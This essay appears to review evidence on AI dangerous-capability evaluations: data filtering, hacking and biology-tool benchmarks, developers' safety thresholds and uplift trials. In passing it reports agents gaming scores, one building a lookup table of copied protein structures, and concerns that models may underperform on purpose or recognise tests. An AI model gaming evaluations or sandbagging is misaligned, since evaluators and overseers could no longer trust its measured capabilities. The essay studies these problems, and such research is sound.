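The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept those that looked harmless, so only 5.0% of that stage's documents were removed.

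The researchers then tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover harmless facts close to dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering also lowered scores on multiple-choice questions, though by less than circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. The researchers found no apparent loss from filtering on tests of 53 other subjects, everyday reasoning, and reading comprehension, but they caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

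We would expect this result if the models had been answering from recall. But the questions test facts, such as what researchers observed in a particular experiment, and most of these can't be deduced. The models were also poor at reasoning. They had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP questions. The experiment is good evidence that filtering removes stored facts, but it shows little about what a model that reasons well could do without them.

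O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, where other teams had mixed results. If they are right, filtering should also work less well on skills that a model can learn from many kinds of document. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models, which learn from biological data, was effective and selective, though not necessarily durable.

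### Picking the longest answer

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rule involves no biology, but it comes within a few points of the unfiltered model's score when the team stopped training it.

Shortcuts like this make the results of a removal experiment hard to interpret. A developer might filter the data perfectly, see a score of 46% and wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. The team therefore made two stricter sets of questions. The first excluded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second contained 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, and the models rated each answer separately.

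Even these sets may not have kept out every shortcut. The team also trained models on biology text with deliberate errors, hoping to lower their scores further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. Such text can't teach true facts if it is made correctly. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

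In another test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well, so the filtered models could still read and use the facts that filtering had removed.

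Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The open-book test supports the narrower claim that the model had not stored the relevant facts. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use supplied information, but no combination of defences worked in every test.

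O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can search for the answer, its user probably can too, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the whole answer is on one page, but less so when the user would have to know which of many pages matter. That seemed to be the difficulty for the novices who had only the internet in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. A filtered model with a search tool might have the same difficulty, or it might search and compare sources much better than they did. We can't tell from the open-book test, because the researchers had already found the right page.

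Whether a model can search for the knowledge it lacks also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide what it may look up, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give only trusted users access to sensitive databases. They see filtering as progress towards inability arguments for such models. But someone who downloads an open model can connect it to any source.

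### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model and a different kind of skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed both before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but kept the general coding tasks.

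Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

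The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still scored about 48 points higher than Kimi K3, about five sixths of the roughly 57-point lead the model had without the cuts.

The true effect of the cuts may be larger or smaller, because the test seems to be short. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), and a test with fewer than about 220 tasks could produce all four only if its number of tasks were a multiple of 21. If there are just 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The jump from 7 tasks to 17 is much too big to be due to chance.

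### Why did the skill survive?

The model may have rebuilt the skill from general coding ability. Exploiting a flaw requires many of the same skills as debugging, such as understanding what a program does, finding where it goes wrong, and trying again when an idea fails. Moonshot kept the training tasks that teach these skills. Its test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model has less to recall.

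The other explanation is that the filter missed a lot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Ordinary programming text also contains a lot about security, including bug reports and fixes, and a filter that left general coding material alone would probably have missed much of it.

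Kimi K3 provides some evidence against the first explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, published an assessment by AISI and its American counterpart that found K3 trailed the leading US models on cyber tasks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 did not fully succeed at any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded at 20 on average. Yet K3 did well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, a model can become a strong programmer without becoming a strong hacker. But this suggestion relies on a US official's allegation about how Moonshot trained K3.

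K3.1 Pro also scored only slightly higher than K3 on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, 61.2% to 55.95%. This gain looks too small to explain such a large jump in hacking, although the two tests have different scales, and a slightly more reliable programmer might finish many more attacks if each attack has many steps.

Both explanations could be partly right. K3 may have stored security knowledge that it could not use well, and K3.1 Pro may have learned to apply it through further practice on long coding tasks. In that case, the skill would depend on both recall and reasoning, and Moonshot's cuts would have removed only the newest knowledge.

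Moonshot could tell these explanations apart by filtering more strictly in stages, starting from the earliest training data. If the original filter missed a lot of security text, the hacking score should keep falling as more is removed, while the general coding score stays about the same. If general coding ability is enough to rebuild the skill, the hacking score should level off. Using smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not code well enough to rebuild the skill, which would make filtering look more effective than it is.

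Two checks need only the two versions that already exist. If the tasks that the released version failed and the other solved mostly resemble well-documented attacks, the filter probably removed recall. If both versions took the test without the hint and the gap between them grew, the hint was probably supplying some of what the filter removed. Either check would need many more than 21 tasks.

The answer matters because a developer can improve an incomplete filter. If the skill comes from general coding ability, though, the developer can remove it only by making the model a worse programmer, which few companies would accept.

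### Rebuilding a tool from a paper

A model that can't recall or work out how to do something may still have access to software that does it. Biologists use specialised AI tools to predict and design proteins and other molecules. Some developers keep the code of these tools private, to sell access or to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) at AISI and SecureBio tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions.

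They chose three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates protein structures. The third is an unnamed private tool for designing molecules. Each agent had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. It made three attempts after reading only the abstract of the paper on the tool, and three after reading the whole paper.

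The researchers scored one function of each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score. The table gives the average of three attempts, with the abstract alone first and the full paper second.

| Agent | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 102 / 101 | 101 / 110 | 20 / 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 / 100 | 82 / 91 | 101 / 100 (copied structures) |
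| Kimi K3 | 101 / 99 | 87 / 92 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 101 / 100 | 68 / 77 | 2 / 18 |

Agents could score above 100% without making a better tool, because they could concentrate on the one measure being scored. Still, they rebuilt the tested function of the two simpler tools well, at an average cost of $13 to $19 per attempt. Having the full paper raised the average score for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and made no clear difference for the other two tools. Withholding the details of a method therefore gave little protection in these tests.

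GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on RFdiffusion3 by building a lookup table, and 86% to 98% of the structures it returned were nearly identical to known ones. The score measured whether a real protein could plausibly fold into a structure, a test that natural proteins pass easily. The researchers counted these attempts as failures because RFdiffusion3 is meant to generate new structures, although a lookup is sensible for someone who needs a known one. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but nearly all their structures lacked one of the two main building patterns of natural proteins, which may have made them easier to get right.

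Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that no agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. This is weak evidence that agents can't do so, because the 12-hour time limit may have been too short for anyone. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's published training code under the same limit, it scored zero.

Another model read the records for signs that the agents were remembering the tools. It found clear or possible signs in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, which is public and widely copied, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the tool whose code is private. The agents did equally well on the private tool, so they could apparently work out a suitable program from a general knowledge of machine learning. But the task was easy enough for every agent to score about 100%, and the paper describing the tool may have been in their training data.

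### Agents that use the tools

An agent can download a publicly available tool instead of rebuilding it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how specialists used to divide the risk. They expected language models to help novices by explaining biology, and biological tools to help experts design things they could not design before. Agents blur this division because they can now operate the tools themselves. A novice can get results from software they could not run alone, and an expert can test far more designs.

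Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also expects agents to coordinate several tools across a whole project. How well they do this seems to depend on the task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists on computer-based tasks. The agents matched or beat the biologists where the procedure was well documented, but results were mixed where the task needed creativity. Even with tools, the agents did best where recall helps most. People would still have to do any laboratory work that followed.

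A developer who tests only a model's knowledge of biology will miss abilities of this kind. The model may lack knowledge of protein design and still complete a design task by choosing the right program and running it correctly. An inability argument about such a model must therefore cover the tools and data that an attacker could connect to it.

Data may be harder to obtain than tools. Righetti and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public protein data it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. They think a shortage of good data may strongly limit the development of new harmful tools, however well agents write code, but that this will vary by biological problem. The ReproBAIT agents did not face this limit, because the researchers gave them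 the data.

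## Do developers still argue that their models are unable?

Filtering is meant to make a model unable to cause harm. Developers had mostly relied on the simpler argument that their models were not yet good enough to be dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said that AI companies were implicitly using low scores to justify calling their models safe.

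The scores soon rose, and by September 2024, two months after LAB-Bench came out, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory protocols, close to the 79% scored by experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments that models lack dangerous capabilities would fail within a year.

### Strong scores without an explanation

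By mid-2025, companies were publishing strong scores and still concluding that their models were not too dangerous. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the companies usually did not explain this conclusion or say what result would have changed their minds.

OpenAI reported results for its o3 model on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It considered one test nearly saturated, meaning scores were close to the maximum, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain what would distinguish a model on the cusp from one past it.

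Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought a model could beat experts and still be safe. A comparison with experts could have disproved the first view, while the second needed evidence about some other obstacle, such as laboratory skill.

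Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that LAB-Bench was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, but it did not mention this in the Claude 4 report.

The cyber reports had similar gaps. Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, up from none for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but the company gave no thresholds.

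Some scores may also have been too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

None of the three companies replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended high thresholds because the tests, unlike real work, do not require a model to keep track of a long project or keep learning. If so, a high score need not be alarming, but a company that accepts this argument needs other evidence that its model is safe. The same reader did not understand why Anthropic thought one Claude 4 model might be dangerous and the other was not.

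### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic had treated the two models differently because its tests of the stronger one, Claude Opus 4, were inconclusive. Its *System card* (2025) for the two models covers ten kinds of evaluation, including uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and computational biology. From these, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require the stronger safeguards that its policy calls AI Safety Level 3. It released the model with those safeguards in May 2025.

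OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it chose to be cautious, and it then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In June, Fortune (2025) had quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as expecting some successors of o3 to reach High. The company's main worry was that models would help people reproduce threats that experts already knew well.

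These decisions changed what a developer does with an inconclusive result. OpenAI had used its tests of o3 to place the model just below the threshold, although they did not rule out that o3 had crossed it. With Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, doubt was enough for the developers to apply safeguards. The argument for release then depended on those safeguards, which were in place even if the developer had misjudged how the model might reach a dangerous result. But developers still need tests to decide when doubt is serious enough to require safeguards, and they face the same problem at the next threshold.

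In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that puts even less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the tests that Anthropic had to rely partly on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

In the same summary, *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic applied safeguards, including automatic filters and access controls, and considered the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

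The latest Claude models show how much now depends on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Since both have the same capabilities, inability cannot explain why access to them differs.

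### Eight weeks in cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models rose quickly in 2026. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, including the cheapest. But OpenAI still maintained that they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

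Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which met "Critical", the company's highest cyber threshold, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported. Both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, also meet it.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not disprove the July claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not acting alone. Even so, in its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cyber tests.

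A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish. To claim that a model is below Critical, OpenAI has to show that the model meets neither condition.

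The condition about complete attacks specifies a goal and leaves the method open, so it depends little on the model's route. But it requires a new strategy. A model that could run the 2025 espionage campaign without human operators, using the same ordinary tools, might therefore fall below Critical, though it may count as High.

### What OpenAI still tests in biology

In biology, OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 models High but not Critical. Ordinary knowledge tests no longer help the company show that a model is below a threshold. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a newer version designed to resist shortcuts, so those shortcuts probably explain little of its performance. The scores exclude questions Astra refused to answer.

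SecureBio found no clear improvement over earlier models. Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised questions. On ReproBAIT, which tests rebuilding biological AI tools, a version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. Copied structures can inflate such scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for High, tests for Critical and "additional informational assessments" separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models are Critical in biology but is not certain, partly because they might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

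The card also includes newer tests, which Turner quotes at length. Bio-Probe, the set of predictions about unpublished experiments, measures a skill that researchers use to choose which hypotheses to test. A low score would be reassuring only if an attacker needed good predictions, and someone who could afford to run every experiment would not need them.

In EUREKA-Bench, a model develops new methods for predicting biological results, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI chose this test because scientific creativity might lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

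Any method that works can earn a high accuracy score. The novelty score depends more on an assumption about how dangerous research happens. A model might combine well-known techniques into a very accurate tool and score poorly for novelty, but the tool would be no less useful. A low novelty score alone therefore doesn't rule out much, though high novelty together with high accuracy could be a warning.

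Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory comes closest to testing a whole task. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and it received no further guidance once a run started.

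In this test, a strength in one part of the work can compensate for a weakness in another, because the result does not depend on a separate score for each skill. However, the model can use only the equipment and actions that the simulation includes. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying amount of uplift, so the test cannot yet support a claim that the model is below a threshold.

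OpenAI's clearest remaining claim that its model is weak comes from a red-teaming exercise. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of Astra without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They gave it short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge who is just starting out. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

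The verdict is evidence about what such an attacker would get by asking a model for ideas. It is weaker evidence about a specialist who asks better questions, or about an agent that generates many ideas and uses software to discard the bad ones. But in biology, checking an idea often takes an experiment, so an agent working this way may be slow. So how far the inability extends depends partly on how easily a model can test its ideas.

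### What Mythos 5.2 did with experts

Anthropic makes a similar claim about Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to this threshold, so judgements made before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

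*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of experts on these viruses wrote the best report overall.

Mythos 5.2 did save people time. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without a model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If the teams used all 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate means the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But the graders and participants were estimating what people could do without the model, which is less reliable than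 watching a second group do the work without it.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a small variation was. The company therefore no longer claims that the model lacks knowledge.

The results of this exercise depend less on the model's route than those of a test of isolated skills, because graders judged what people and the model produced together. The experts could supply the judgement that the model lacked, and even the best plans scored poorly. But a real project could last months, which would give a team time to reject bad suggestions and try again. The low scores are therefore good evidence of what experts can do with the model in 16 hours, but much weaker evidence of what a determined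 team could eventually do.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have meant that it had. Stein-Perlman made much the same objection in 2025. Anthropic now publishes more about what went wrong in the work, but it does not state that number, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came. Mowshowitz is also not convinced that this method would detect, before release, that a model had overcome these failures.

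### Where claims of inability survive

Developers can still make a simpler case for weaker models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, notes that the model does not advance the company's capabilities beyond those of its stronger models. This is useful evidence because models that do worse on one test usually do worse on others. But the argument holds only if Sonnet 5 is no better than the stronger models at anything that matters for a dangerous task, including skills nobody tested.

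The comparison also has to include safeguards. If a stronger model is safe because it cannot cause harm, a model that is weaker in every relevant way is safe too. But if the stronger model is safe because of its filters, the weaker one needs adequate filters of its own or separate evidence that it cannot cause harm. GPT-6.2 Sol is weaker than Astra in cybersecurity, but that was not enough to show it was unable, since both models meet the Critical threshold.

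Sol remains below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which Astra has reached. Anthropic also considers Mythos 5.2 to be below its threshold for speeding up AI research, but Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast because of AI. A measure of overall speed does not depend on which research skills a model has, so it can capture the speedup from a model that has poor ideas but runs many experiments.

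Physical work is the obstacle that depends least on how a model thinks. Whether a model recalls a procedure or works it out, a person or an automated laboratory has to handle the materials before a biological weapon exists. This limits what a model can do alone. In Active Site's trial, novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed such work in eight weeks. The trial does not support the same conclusion about trained scientists, or about a model connected to laboratory equipment. Most cyberattacks need no such physical step, which may help explain why OpenAI's models reached Critical in cybersecurity before biology.

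## What evidence would hold whichever route a model takes?

The examiner testing who could multiply could have avoided false reassurance by setting whole multiplications and marking only the answers, because the person with the memorised tables would then have passed. Some proposals for testing AI models work on this principle, while others accept that testers will miss some routes and try to limit the damage. One way to compare them is to ask whether the conclusion still follows if the model succeeds in a way nobody listed.

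### Marking only the answer

A whole-task test gives a model a goal and scores whether the model reaches it. Success shows that the model can reach the goal, whatever route it took. Failure is broader evidence than failure on a skill test, because it counts against every route open to the model in that setting, including routes nobody had thought of. But it doesn't count against routes the setting closed off, such as deceiving employees when the simulated network has none, or any route too slow for the time limit.

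Open Philanthropy asked for tests of this kind in its 2025 call. For cyberattacks, it wanted tests that cover an attack from beginning to end, with scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do. It preferred direct tests of a dangerous ability over tests of general precursors such as coding, and it wanted tasks that take people days or more and challenge world-class experts. Such tests are expensive. The call, which also covered other research on evaluation, expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

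Some of the call's other preferences could still tie tests to the human route. It favoured tasks that "mirror tasks done by human professionals", though it accepted other designs if applicants could justify them. It also preferred fine-grained marks to a simple pass or fail. Partial marks can show how close a failing model is to succeeding. But if testers give them for completing expected steps, a model that skips those steps will look further from success than it is.

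A realistic test can also be dangerous itself. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that they should not do so after the recent containment failures. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that a test modelled closely on a real threat may have to stay private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. So testers always leave something out. With a whole-task test, they don't need to assume that the model must take particular steps, but they still have to assume that the missing parts would not have changed the result.

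### People and models as one system

In most misuse, a person works with the model and may supply what it lacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes testing the two together. People do a task with ordinary tools, the model does the same task alone, and other people do it with the model's help. The result does not depend on which partner contributed which skill, so it still holds if the model recalls something the testers expected the person to work out.

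The paper's main measure is the uplift ratio, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. It was 5.4 for the Virology Capabilities Test in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, and 0.8 for the three core tasks of the Active Site trial. A second ratio divides people's score with the model by either their score alone or the model's score alone, whichever is higher. On LAB-Bench it was 0.7, because models did better alone than novices did with their help.

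If nobody succeeds without the model, the uplift ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, the infinite ratio may be due to chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, as in the Active Site trial, there is about an even chance that nobody in a comparison group of ten will succeed.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends trials large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and gives a ratio of five as an example. That threshold would be too high for many purposes. For example, a fivefold increase is impossible if more than a fifth of people succeed unaided. Among the nine published evaluations of harmful tasks that the paper lists, the reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. Four of the nine gave no sample size, and only one released its data.

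When a trial finds no significant uplift, the paper recommends that researchers show that any effect lies within limits they set beforehand. The Active Site result would pass this check if the limit were a fivefold increase but fail if it were a doubling.

A safe task still has to stand in for the harmful one. The paper suggests describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as the expertise and the knowledge of biology it requires, and using them to calculate how similar two tasks are. Under this proposal, a stand-in would be acceptable if uplift on the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.25. This is lenient, because such a correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The 18 numbers may also reflect how similar tasks are for people rather than for models. Two tasks that need the same human expertise could be very different for a model trained on a great deal of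 text about only one of them. The paper offers the scheme as an example that researchers would still have to validate.

### How long a trial's result lasts

METR has published five lessons from one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, and the first is about timing. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. The post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model in between. This works only where a company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, and not where people have downloaded the model, because the company cannot recall it.

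The second lesson is that skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also took four people over a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model is fairly simple.

Third, many important threats will need harder trials. Active Site directly tested only whether novices could do laboratory work. Teams of experts working on new designs are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define. Fourth, a trial may understate what a model will make possible, because participants may still be learning to use it and others may need months to build tools around it. Finally, companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since recent filters for weapons-related requests probably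 took teams of engineers months to build.

A trial that scores the final result lets participants and models reach it in any way the rules allow. But the task usually covers only one way of causing harm. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

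Interviewees also described how results can become outdated. A model can change during a study, and one researcher found that the same model refused more requests after an update. The comparison group also changes as AI becomes part of the ordinary tools that people without the model still use. Measured uplift could then stay small even as everyone becomes more capable, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

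A finding that a model gives uplift stays useful longer than a finding that it doesn't. A commenter on SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards work. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the trial, and it becomes less useful with each new release.

Romero-Severson and colleagues object to large trials designed to give a yes-or-no answer. They concluded from their work at Los Alamos that uplift studies should describe in detail how a model changes what people do, and that seeking statistical power does not make sense. They think regulators do not currently need an unambiguous answer. But companies have to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and a description of ten people cannot show how often novices succeed. The Active Site trial had the advantages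 of both approaches. It was large enough to estimate how often novices finish, and the researchers kept participants' conversations and notebooks, so others could later discover how often people had chosen the wrong materials.

### Predicting results before seeing them

Since trials are slow, some researchers hope to estimate uplift from quicker tests, which SecureBio calls "correlates of uplift". If participants in a trial failed because the model gave bad advice about a particular step, a newer model that gives good advice should do better on a benchmark question about that step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a formula to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using weights fitted to earlier trials. There are few large trials to fit the weights to, and the formula assumes that a given score corresponds to the same uplift for a new model as it did for the old ones.

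Researchers can check assumptions like this by predicting a result and then comparing it with what happens. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that evaluators try to predict test results before running the tests, to find out how well they understand a new system. A badly wrong prediction may reveal that the model is using a route nobody had listed.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at several institutions, including AISI, reports a similar result. The researchers started with questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. Language models acting as judges were given only correct answers to these easy questions, with the full record of how each model had reached them, and compared the records in pairs. The researchers used the comparisons to predict how well the next half-year's models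 would do on harder questions. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when they assumed that each new model was as good as the average older one.

They then repeated the exercise for early 2025, when the first models that reason at length before answering had just entered the data. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three older-type models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale of ability. On the simplest version of such a scale, an error of that size means that a model predicted to get half of a set of equally hard questions right would actually get 89% to 95% right. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still far higher than for the older type.

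Greater ability alone doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts failed. In the main tests, the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the older ones. The method worked for models that were better than their predecessors but failed when models began solving problems in a new way. The evidence covers only one subject and five models, but it is the clearest published case of a change of route making a forecast of ability inaccurate.

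*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows that, in ordinary cases, a model's scores on some benchmarks can predict its scores on others fairly well. The researchers hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. For the typical model among the 84 they tried, the median error was 7.6%, but ten models did not meet the study's 15% standard. Someone who wants to save money on testing might accept that, but a search for unusual routes should start with those ten.

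Predicting the results takes little extra work when testers are going to run the test anyway. But they can check their predictions only on tasks that are safe to run, so a good record does not prove that they could predict the result of a harmful one. The record is also least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is when testers need it most.

### Saying in advance what would count

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. This produces no new evidence about the model. If the model succeeds by a route those assumptions don't cover, the evaluation's conclusion doesn't hold, but anyone can see which assumption was wrong.

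Researchers can also register their plans for trials in advance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers and arrange independent reviews before anyone collects data. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested asking specialists beforehand how good the stand-in task is and what each possible result would imply. A company that did this would have to say what score would change its mind, as Stein-Perlman asks.

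Registering a plan costs much less than running a trial, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a list of routes is complete. Publishing a detailed list could also help attackers, so outsiders may see only part of it.

### Distance to harm

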